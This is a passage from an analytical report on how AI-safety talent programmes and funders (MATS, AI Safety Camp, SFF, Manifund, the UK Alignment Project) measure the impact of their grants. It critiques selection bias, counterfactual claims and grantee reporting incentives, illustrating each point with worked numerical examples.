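A later survey, from 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns in its analysis that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. The analysis is also inconsistent, as its table shows 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations while its written summary gives 50–80% or more.

### What selection alone can produce

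Even a perfect count of alumni working in AI safety would not show what the programme contributed, because a selective programme can admit people who would have entered the field anyway. MATS (2026) reports making about 120 offers from a pool of 2,200 applicants for its summer programme, or roughly 5%. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a programme that teaches nothing, and 200 of them would enter the field without it. If the programme admitted 100 applicants at random, about ten would later work in AI safety. If it selected well enough that 60 of the 100 came from that group of 200, it could report that 60% of its alumni entered the field.

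Now suppose the programme does help, and 80 of the 100 enter the field instead of 60, so it has added 20 people. If each place costs $40,000, the funder has paid $50,000 for each graduate who entered the field, but $200,000 for each one the programme added.

In MATS's survey, 30 per cent of fellows said they would have come without a stipend, which hints at how many would have entered alignment research anyway. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters suggests in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated were the most likely to find their own way into the field. That is plausible, but they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they expected the programme to help them a great deal.

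The survey also asked directly about counterfactual impact, and 78% of those who answered said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. These answers are hard to use because "possibly" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

Kidd replies that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner. In the example above, speed could account for a third of the benefit. If the 60 fellows who would have entered anyway start six months earlier, the field gains 30 person-years of research. If only the next three years of research matter, the 20 additional people contribute 60 person-years. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

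The benefit also depends on whether employers would have filled the jobs with equally good people anyway. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If junior researchers are plentiful, many graduates may be taking jobs that other capable applicants would have got. Only employers can say how good their second choice was, and none of the programmes Thomas-Walters examined has published evidence on this.

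Programmes can better judge their effect on careers if they record applicants' plans in advance. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, traced 342 people who took its course in 2022 and found 123 (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety. Of these, 18 had already been doing so before the course and 85 had wanted to. The other 20, or 6% of the alumni, had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. The 6% figure probably understates the course's impact, since the course may also have helped some of the 85, but it is much better evidence than the 36% that people changed direction.

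### Applicants just below the line

A better test would compare the last applicants admitted with the first ones rejected, as with the marginal projects in the 2015 competition. A large difference in their later careers would mostly be due to the programme. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published data on this or any other comparison group. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

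Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Programmes already hold applicants' scores, and most people's jobs and publications are public, so an evaluator could study past cohorts without sending a survey or changing how anyone is admitted. The programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

The method would need some adjustment for MATS, which has no single cut-off. In summer 2026, applicants reached the final stage based on their scores, but each group of mentors then ranked its own candidates. The fairest comparison is probably between the 63 people on the waiting list and the lowest-ranked people the same mentors accepted.

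Admitted and rejected applicants may be very similar. In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that application data explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. However, mentors rated only the people they had admitted, so these results cannot show that the rejected applicants were equally good.

Small sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose 80% of 63 admitted applicants enter the field, compared with 60% of 63 people on the waiting list. The margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 16 points either way, so the programme's effect could be from 4 to 36 points. Combining several cohorts or programmes would narrow the range.

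Rejected applicants may also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. An evaluator should keep applicants in the group the first decision put them in, even if they later get in. Dropping those who later get in would remove some of the most determined people from the rejected group and make the programme look better than it is.

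This comparison would be most useful for deciding whether to pay for more places. It would be less useful for judging whether the whole programme is worthwhile, because a few exceptional fellows, who are rarely near the cut-off, may produce most of the value.

Kidd opposed a stronger test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants. He argued that time is short, that results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that mentors volunteer on the understanding that they can choose whom to work with. These are serious objections to random selection, but not to looking up what happened to past applicants. ML4Good, which runs short courses, plans to follow the people it rejects from its next cohort.

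### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp organises newcomers into small teams that work part-time on a research project, mostly online. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Arb tried to estimate how many people became safety researchers because of the camp.

Arb was not fully independent. The organisers paid it, its directors had attended the camp, and the report names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Leech left the main work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp.

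Holton's team surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Because so few people answered, the team also looked up the careers of all 101 participants in three online camps. The organisers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. Arb's different measures imply very different costs per new researcher:

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
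|---|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 (21%) | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 (17%) | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| First published after the camp, had little earlier research experience and plausibly changed direction | 8 of 101 (8%) | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, assuming it was not pivotal for anyone who did not reply | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,000 | $187,000 |

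Arb preferred the 8% figure and was 70% confident that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. That range implies a cost of $6,000 to $60,000, but the summary gives $12,000 to $30,000. Arb got the narrower range by pairing the small budget with the 5% rate and the large budget with the 10% rate. That would make sense if a better-funded camp converted a larger share of its participants, but there is no way to tell from the data whether it does. None of these costs includes participants' unpaid time.

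The 8% also depends on Arb's judgement of who would have entered the field anyway. Arb acknowledges in its report that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. It had no comparison group, and it did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one programme. Holton replied that the main estimate used three camps with a similar format. That answers the objection for those three camps, but a donor in 2024 was funding a later version of the programme. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund thought well of the fund's grants to the early camps but recommended against supporting a later one because its project leaders seemed much weaker.

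Arb compared the cost of creating a new researcher, which it rounded up to $40,000, with the $80,000 needed to fund an existing one for a year, and tentatively favoured creating new researchers. Kidd called this a false equivalence and argued that the field had a greater shortage of mentors than of money. The new researcher will also need a salary. As Arb recognised, the case for the camp is much stronger if a university, company or government pays that salary instead of the same donors.

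### Asking researchers what influenced them

Arb and MATS each started with a programme and looked for its effects. Coefficient Giving has also started with people in the field and asked how they got there. In 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it surveyed people whose careers its advisers considered especially promising. It invited 242 people and offered each of them $200. According to Open Philanthropy, 217 (90%) replied, even though the survey took most of them two to three hours.

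The high response rate reduces bias from people not replying, but not from the choice of whom to invite. Some of the advisers who made that choice worked at organisations the survey asked about. Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, describes the results as mostly "data about success stories". People who lost interest after attending a programme, or were put off by it, were unlikely to be invited.

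In a similar survey in 2023, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list of options. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team funded. University groups came first, named by 82 of 329 people, followed by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, named by 66. Only six named MATS, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting.

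Bergal lists several reasons for caution. The team found some of the respondents through the programmes it was trying to evaluate, and people may have thought of those programmes because the programmes' funder was asking. The first problem alone could have a large effect. Suppose funded programmes were a major influence on a third of the field. If half of the respondents came from lists that the programmes supplied and all of them named a programme, while the other half reflected the field as a whole, the survey result would be 67%.

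80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the finding as evidence that efforts to expand the field are effective, but its readers may not know about these limits. 80,000 Hours was itself one of the most commonly named influences, and it discloses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

People also tend to have several influences, so more than one programme can claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal that it would not exist without MATS, but he also credited personal grants, people who encouraged him and the donors who provided his starting capital. Arb's survey respondents listed Apollo among the projects that involved people they had met at AI Safety Camp. These accounts may all be accurate, but adding them up would count the same success more than once, as it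 would with FAR.AI's several funders.

### What the grantee knows

The staff of a training programme know much more about its results than its funder does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. They know which mentors neglected their fellows, which graduates left the field and how many people ignored the alumni survey. They also need the next grant, and they usually choose what to report.

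A programme can mislead without stating anything false by reporting only its best figure. Suppose its true success rate is 60%, and it can calculate the rate in six ways, using different cohorts or definitions of success. If the results typically differ from 60% by about ten points, purely by chance, the highest of the six will average about 73%. Thomas-Walters found that some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertisements and fundraising appeals. LASR Labs gave its 90% placement rate in recruitment posts and the Talos Fellowship gave its 70% in a request for donations, but neither had published a full report.

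AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd suspects that it did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. He adds that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. The largest funder may therefore know much more about MATS's impact than smaller donors, who have to rely on what MATS chooses to release.

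Funders could reduce the asymmetry by running the alumni surveys themselves. The $200 payments in 2020 came to at most $43,400, a tiny fraction of the capacity-building budget, and the response rate was about twice that of MATS's 2024 survey. A funder could also contact the rejected applicants of several programmes at once. But alumni who hope for a grant may flatter the funder too, so an outside firm should collect the answers and pass them on without names.

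Funders could also ask every programme the same questions, such as how many people it admitted, how many it traced, how many were working full-time on AI safety after 18 months, and how much it cost in total. Setting the definitions before anyone sees the data would help. Coefficient Giving has said that it is considering clearer standards for how grantees track their results.

Standard questions could do harm if funders rewarded the highest placement rate, because that would push programmes towards the applicants who needed them least. One programme might admit 100 people, 60 of whom would have entered the field anyway, and raise that number to 80. Another might admit 100 less obvious candidates and raise the number from 10 to 40. The second programme adds 30 people to the field, compared with 20 for the first, but its placement rate is half as high.

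Better questions will not help much if a programme loses its grant by answering honestly. Suppose a funder renews 90% of grants when the report is good and 60% when the grantee admits a serious problem. It discovers 20% of hidden problems and never renews those grants. A grantee who hides a problem then has a 72% chance of renewal (0.8 × 0.9), compared with 60% for one who admits it. The funder can make honesty the better choice by renewing 75% of grants when the grantee admits a problem, or by checking carefully enough to discover 40% of hidden problems, which lowers the chance of renewal for those who hide them to 54%.

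No AI safety funder appears to have published a renewal policy of this kind. Renewing grants more leniently would keep some weak programmes going, and checking more would take up grantmakers' scarce time. An easier step would be to ask every grantee for its worst result of the year and what it changed in response, so that programmes that report a failure no longer stand out.

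## Judging early grants by later funding: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund

A funder can judge an early grant by whether other funders later paid for the same project, which requires no information from the grantee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does this routinely. It gives some individuals bigger budgets when a later panel also favours the projects they backed early. Manifund has used one very large later grant to argue that its whole programme has paid for itself.

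### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 its 12 "recommenders" endorsed $34.33 million in grants, above the $10–20 million the fund had expected, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $29 million of this was for work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

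SFF chooses grants through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they assess, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually starts high and falls to zero where more money would be useless. Software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time assigning a small sum from one recommender's budget to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, given what the applicant has already received from all recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The donor sets the budgets by drawing similar curves for the recommenders, so the recommenders the donor trusts more get to direct more money.

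Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, assess a team building a detector and a training course. To keep the example short, the software assigns $100,000 per turn. The recommenders value each dollar as follows:

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna on the detector | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Anna on the course | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben on the detector | 2 | 1 | 0 |
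| Ben on the course | 9 | 5 | 1 |

If Anna and Ben each have $200,000, Anna gives her first $100,000 to the detector (10 against 6) and Ben gives his to the course (9 against 1). They make the same choices on their second turns (7 against 3 for Anna, 5 against 0 for Ben), so each applicant receives $200,000. If the donor instead gives Anna $300,000 and Ben $100,000, Anna has three turns and Ben has one. Anna gives her third $100,000 to the detector as well (4 against 3), so the detector receives $300,000 and the course receives $100,000.

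Recommenders don't vote, so Ben cannot block funding for the detector, even though he thinks it is nearly worthless. This suits hits-based giving, because an unusual project needs only one enthusiastic recommender. SFF adds a small element of consensus with a simulated recommender whose curves average everyone else's. The simulated recommender accounted for about a tenth of the money in 2025.

It is therefore hard to tell from an S-process grant what each recommender thought of the project. Anna pays nothing towards the course, but only because Ben pays for the part she values most. The same problem applies to SFF's 2025 recommendation of $276,000 for Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. One group of recommenders supplied $195,000, another supplied $80,000 and a third supplied nothing. The third group may have thought little of Timaeus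 or been content to let the others pay.

### Speculation grants

The S-process is slow. In 2026, applicants waited about five months after the deadline for a decision. SFF also makes speculation grants, which an individual "speculator" can approve within about a week. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) reports about 40 speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. A speculation grant counts towards whatever the panel later recommends, so an applicant who receives $50,000 from a speculator and a recommendation of $200,000 from the panel gets another $150,000.

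SFF then adjusts the speculator's budget according to the panel's opinion of the project. In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The panel's curves imply that those dollars did 66% as much good, on average, as the best dollar in the round, so SFF values the grant at $33,000. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the programme as a whole, and in this example he pays three times the assessed value. This adds $99,000 to Alice's remaining $150,000, bringing her budget to $249,000. The addition gives her more influence over Tallinn's giving, but she receives no money herself.

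At that rate, Alice's budget grows whenever a grant does more than a third as much good per dollar as the best one. A speculator with ordinary judgement can therefore appear successful when Tallinn is expanding the programme. Comparing speculators with one another is more informative, but grant size can distort that comparison too. The score uses the top of the panel's curve, where money does the most good. If a curve falls in a straight line from its highest value to zero at $200,000, the first $50,000 averages 88% of the maximum value per dollar, while the full $200,000 averages only 50%. A speculator who makes small grants will therefore look better per dollar than one who makes large grants to the same projects.

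A bigger limitation is that the score measures agreement with a panel that meets a few months later, before most research projects can produce results. A speculator can do well by predicting what the panel will favor, even if the panel is wrong. The panel and the speculators also overlap, since five of the nine recommenders SFF named in 2025 are on its list of speculators. SFF removes a speculator's own curves when it scores that speculator's grants, but it keeps the curves of colleagues who may think alike.

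The panel also sees few projects that the speculators turned down. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant. The method can therefore show that a speculator chose poorly, but it seldom shows that all the speculators missed a good project.

SFF's 2025 figures may overstate how closely the speculators and the panel agreed. The panel's recommendations covered $6.15 million of the speculation grants SFF had already paid out, and only $0.59 million exceeded them. But seven organisations on SFF's published list account for the whole $0.59 million, and the panel recommended some money for each of them. The figure therefore appears to exclude any speculation grants to applicants for whom the panel recommended nothing, which would be the speculators' clearest mistakes. Many of the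 early grants were also small enough to be easy to endorse. AI Safety Camp, for example, had received $20,000, and the panel recommended $200,000.

### What the panel had time to judge

The panel's opinion would be a better test of early grants if recommenders could investigate applicants properly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, describes the 2026 round, his fourth, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). SFF asked recommenders for 30 hours. He has consistently spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt he had far too little time. The panel had over 200 applications, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though his opinion of SFF remained positive overall.

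Another recommender from that round wrote a harsher account, *SFF is very suboptimal*. This critic probably read no application in full, and reports that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. SFF's operator replied that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form an opinion on only 50. Even so, 30 hours for 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, without counting meetings or skimming.

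Some recommenders also drew curves that did not reflect their views. According to the critic, one experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of the curves after the critic objected. A commenter who thought they might be this recommender said that the choice made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism. Since SFF calculates speculators' rewards from the same curves, a badly drawn curve can reduce the budget of a speculator who chose well.

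Recommenders must also decide how to treat projects that other funders might support. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), Mowshowitz explains that he gave low priority to training programmes and other indirect work in the 2024 round, partly because he expected others to fund them. That is a sensible way to spend limited money, but it makes the panel's curves a poor measure of quality. A speculator who found an excellent training programme could lose budget because another donor was likely to fund it.

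The critic thought the 2026 panel made the opposite mistake by paying too little attention to what Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would fund anyway. If recommenders differ this much in how they account for other donors, an outsider cannot tell whether a project got a large recommendation because it was especially good or because it was especially short of money.

SFF is also poorly placed to correct its opinions later. The critic writes that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* makes a similar objection to the method in general, though a commenter replied that it overstates the problem at SFF. Three to six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return, and the paid staff and many speculators stay on. Their memories are useful, but a funder that wants to know what an old grant achieved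 needs to assign someone to find out.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had helped design SFF's speculation grants, launched a new version of the S-process that is open to many donors. According to his *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round and planned further rounds every three months. The first round's recommendations were due by 22 October.

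Donors can rank projects themselves or rank "evaluators" whose choices they want to follow. When several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

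Habryka's changes address some of the complaints about SFF. Evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise, which is how Mowshowitz planned to work in the first round. The platform will let evaluators in later rounds see earlier comments on an organisation. It also gives evaluators AI tools without requiring them to use a set method.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money donors give on their advice, whether or not the projects succeed. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that people who compete for a donor's trust will recommend what the donor wants to hear. Habryka replied that evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another's choices, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and have a reason to present a united front. Open criticism probably exposes weak arguments, but donors new to the field may still have trouble telling which of two confident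 evaluators is right, and three months is too short for research results to settle the question.

Lightcone Commons keeps a form of speculation grant. A donor can give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages donors to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices the evaluators rate highly, and to repay part of the money when a project narrowly misses the funding cutoff. As at SFF, the grantor's reward depends on how another group judges the grants soon after they are made.

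### Manifund's hits and misses

Manifund gives experts budgets for grants of their own choosing, and it has run this programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. Unlike SFF, Manifund has reviewed some of its early grants after a year or more. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, chose three that he admired and three that he thought suited the programme less well:

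| Project | Amount | Richardson's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Good: its first funding, which let it start months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Good: subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 |
| Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Good: quick money that attracted other donors |
| A confidential AI benchmark by Epoch AI | $200,000 | Poor fit: little public information, and it might speed up AI progress |
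| A publication on AI safety by the Center for AI Safety | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the organisation |
| SaferAI, which studies risk management | $100,000 | Poor fit: perhaps growing too fast for its leaders |

Austin Chen of Manifund said in a note that some of the organisations in the second group deserved much more money. He thought the grants were poor examples of what regrantors could add because these organisations were already established and had other funders. The review is therefore mainly about counterfactual impact, which makes it more useful than a list of popular projects. It is also fairly frank in reporting that Leech's new review attracted about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and that one of the two regrantors who funded it was less sure than Richardson that it had been a good grant.

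Hendrycks disputed his place on the list because the publication was only two weeks old. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his earlier grant for WMDP (a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge), which was similar and had a longer track record. Manifund (2026) included WMDP among its best grants in a fundraising appeal the following year. Manifund seems to have worried less about a regrantor's ties to a project once the project had done well.

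The 2026 appeal describes six successes and no disappointments. Besides Timaeus, ChinaTalk and WMDP, the successes include Apollo Research and the makers of software for studying how AI models work internally. Another was a $7,200 grant for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Anthropic's Claude helped rank the grants. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is hits-based.

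That is true only if the successes are large and the grants helped to cause them. If 3% of safety projects succeed no matter who funds them first, a programme that supports 201 projects will have about six impressive successes to report. Manifund has quantified only two of its successes. It estimates a roughly tenfold return on Apollo Research, based on its guess that the company raised about $20 million in 2026. Investors in a company may expect a profit, so their money is weaker evidence of a safety benefit than a grant would be. Manifund relies most on its other estimate.

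### A 53-fold return on Timaeus

In August 2023 four regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000. SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving made it two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the organisation to which Coefficient Giving committed $160 million.

Manifund (2026) asks what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup and its donors had been investors. The calculation has four steps:

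1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, of which regrantors gave about 24%.
2. Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's grant, which is $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 is therefore now worth 53 times as much, or $7.6 million.

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on its whole regranting programme, so it concludes that this one grant more than paid for everything.

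The 20% is a judgement. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, by Manifund's reckoning. Manifund chose a lower share because much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and came from the institute. The conclusion depends heavily on this choice:

| Timaeus's share of the $160 million | Return on money raised in 2023 | Value of the regrantors' stake |
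|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 13.6% | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million |

If Timaeus's share is below about 14%, the stake is worth less than the programme cost. A share of 10% is quite plausible, because Coefficient Giving might have made a very large grant to Irving with a different group of colleagues. The claim also narrowly fails if Timaeus's share stays at 20% but Manifund counts only the money Coefficient Giving has committed unconditionally, which makes the stake worth just under $5.2 million.

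Another flaw in Manifund's startup comparison is that it leaves out dilution. When a startup raises more money, it issues new shares, so its early investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was 20%, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the regrantors' holding to 51% of its original size (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and its value to $3.9 million. Even with a 20% share of the Resolution grant, the stake would cover the programme's cost only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% of itself each year.

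### What later funding can show

By 2025 Coefficient Giving could read two years of Timaeus's papers, which the first regrantors could not. Its decision to pay $3.5 million in two grants is therefore some evidence that the regrantors' early funding was sensible, and probably better evidence than a grantee's own progress report. Both grants also went to Timaeus itself, so there is no need to estimate its share. Manifund's method, applied to these two grants alone, gives a return of about sixfold and values the regrantors' stake at roughly $840,000.

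But the method counts a later funder's spending as a benefit. Investors pay a high price for a startup because they expect to share its profits, and an early investor can sell to them. Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend its $160 million on research that does not yet exist. If Resolution discovers nothing useful, the early grant to Timaeus will still show a 53-fold return. If Coefficient Giving had committed $320 million for the same research, the return would have doubled.

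The evidence on Timaeus's research is more modest. Richardson notes that Timaeus has published many papers and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thinks its work has shown that its approach is worth pursuing, but says he is not well placed to judge how likely it is to succeed. FutureSearch forecast a slightly less than even chance that two outside groups or researchers would build on Timaeus's methods by the end of 2028.

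It also matters whether the early grant influenced the later ones. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got that money anyway. If Hoogland is right, the early grant did more good and the regrantors deserve more credit for what followed, but SFF's decision is weaker evidence that they chose well, because it was not an independent check on their judgement.

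The people involved also knew one another. Evan Hubinger, who gave most of the first grant, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Ryan Kidd, another of the four regrantors, directs MATS. Richardson reasonably sees this as an advantage, because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that an ordinary donor could not. The connection also means that MATS could claim credit for the same success.

Later funding mostly reflects one organisation's preferences. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of known 2025 giving by the main safety funders, and it does not support every group that other experts admire. In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that it was unwilling to fund Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's nonprofit, although its recommenders had found Lightcone highly effective. Adam Gleave, the regrantor who supported SaferAI, noted that SaferAI could not take Coefficient Giving's money. Early donors to such groups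 will look unsuccessful by Manifund's measure, even though their grants may be the hardest to replace.

A growing field also makes everyone's early grants look better. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety research more than tripled in 2025, so an organisation that kept the same share of it would have raised over three times as much as the year before. To show that its regrantors choose unusually well, Manifund would need to compare their grantees with other projects first funded in 2023, including those the regrantors turned down.

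### The case for early money

Manifund mainly replies that donors undervalue early and fast money, and tend to admire a fund for supporting a good organisation without asking when it did so. In Manifund's view, the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. It also complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay to save its own money. The project then loses months to fundraising, even if everyone thinks it is good.

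Getting money sooner can be valuable even when a project would have found it eventually. Suppose a $143,000 grant lets a research group start three months earlier, and the group later grows to spend $3 million a year. By any date after that, it will have done three more months of work at full size than it would have without the grant. That work costs $750,000, or about five times the grant. Later funders have to pay for it, so they share the credit. Still, a fivefold return is a more reasonable estimate of what early money adds than a 53-fold one, and evaluators can check it against what the founders would have done without the grant. Hoogland says Manifund's money let his team start months earlier.

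Manifund supports its case for speed with the forecast *AI 2040*, which predicts that the leading AI company will be three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. The comparison is loose. A three-month lead may matter a great deal to a company's ability to slow down safely, but a donor cannot use that to estimate the value of three months of one nonprofit's research.

Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because a new regrantor can start with the few excellent projects they know personally. The argument supports having many regrantors with small budgets more than it supports Manifund's plan to give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors, whose later choices may be weaker than the ones that made their reputation.

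### Paying early donors back

Manifund would like to create an impact market, in which early donors would hold a claim on a project's good effects and a larger funder could buy that claim once the project had succeeded. With such a market, the regrantors might have sold their claim on Timaeus at the time of the merger and spent the money on new projects. SFF's speculation grants already work partly like this, but speculators have no claim to sell and gain a larger budget instead.

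A reader of Manifund's post suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving is likely to support, and repayment would give them a reason to fund those projects immediately. The reader thought this would help if small funders are faster and do more good per dollar. Repayment would leave the project with $50,000 less unless Coefficient Giving increased its grant.

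Mowshowitz makes a different case for retroactive funding, meaning money given to reward past work. He argues that donors who ask only what their next dollar will achieve encourage organisations to put their most valuable projects at risk, because an organisation that has protected its best work appears to need the money less. He would therefore give people with exceptional records more than their next project alone seems to justify.

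These schemes are only as good as the judgement of whoever pays at the end. They also tend to reward success without penalising harm. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of damage. Its average value is zero, but an investor with a claim on its benefits would expect to gain 5 units, because the claim is worth 10 units if the project succeeds and nothing if it does damage. This is a serious weakness in AI safety, where a project such as Epoch AI's benchmark might either help people to understand AI or speed up its development.

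Repaying early donors as soon as a larger funder backs a project would also reward them for predicting that funder's preferences. A better scheme might repay half immediately and hold the other half for three years. Experts who had no part in either grant would then judge the research, and could withhold the second payment if it had proved useless or harmful. SFF could adjust its speculators' budgets in the same way. Early donors would get less money back quickly, but they would have a reason to care how the research turned out.

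## Government panels: the UK Alignment Project, ARIA and the US National Science Foundation

The UK government already withholds money from alignment researchers until it sees evidence of progress, though for a month at a time rather than for years. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body under the science ministry, leads the Alignment Project, which pays grantees each month for work they have done. Two other public bodies also fund AI safety research. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lets one programme director choose a set of projects and change course later. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) relies on academic reviewers and asks grantees to write public accounts of what they achieved.

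### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI rejected most applications at the first stage and shortlisted 101, about one in eight. The coalition funded 60 of those (59%).

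At that stage, applicants could write up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget, and list five earlier pieces of work. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for judging these applications. If ten reviewers had divided 800 applications over five working days, each would have had about half an hour per application. AISI has not published how many reviewers it used or whether it kept to this timetable.

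The reviewers applied five criteria:

| Criterion | What the reviewers looked for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's research priorities |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives that the team can reach within its time and budget |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement on existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to their use, for example by companies or regulators |
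| Capacity | A team, a record and a budget that make success likely |

An application had to pass all five criteria, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This rule favours proposals with no weak point over those with one great strength. Suppose an unconventional proposal has a 95% chance of passing each of four criteria, but only a 40% chance on feasibility because nobody has tried the method. A conventional proposal has an 85% chance on each of the five. If the chances are independent, the conventional proposal is more likely to pass (44% against 33%), even if the unconventional project would be worth ten times as much.

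None of the five criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant, although AISI's *Grants* invites proposals to the smaller Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur". Applicants to the Alignment Project had to declare any other funding for the work, which is a partial check. AISI could learn more by finding out what became of the 41 shortlisted teams that lost, as Open Philanthropy could have done with the losing finalists of 2015. AISI would be well placed to do this because its staff helped those teams write their plans.

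### The research sponsor

Each shortlisted team worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who advised on its aims, methods, risks and budget. A separate panel then judged the full application, and a selection board made the final decision. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favour a proposal one has helped improve.

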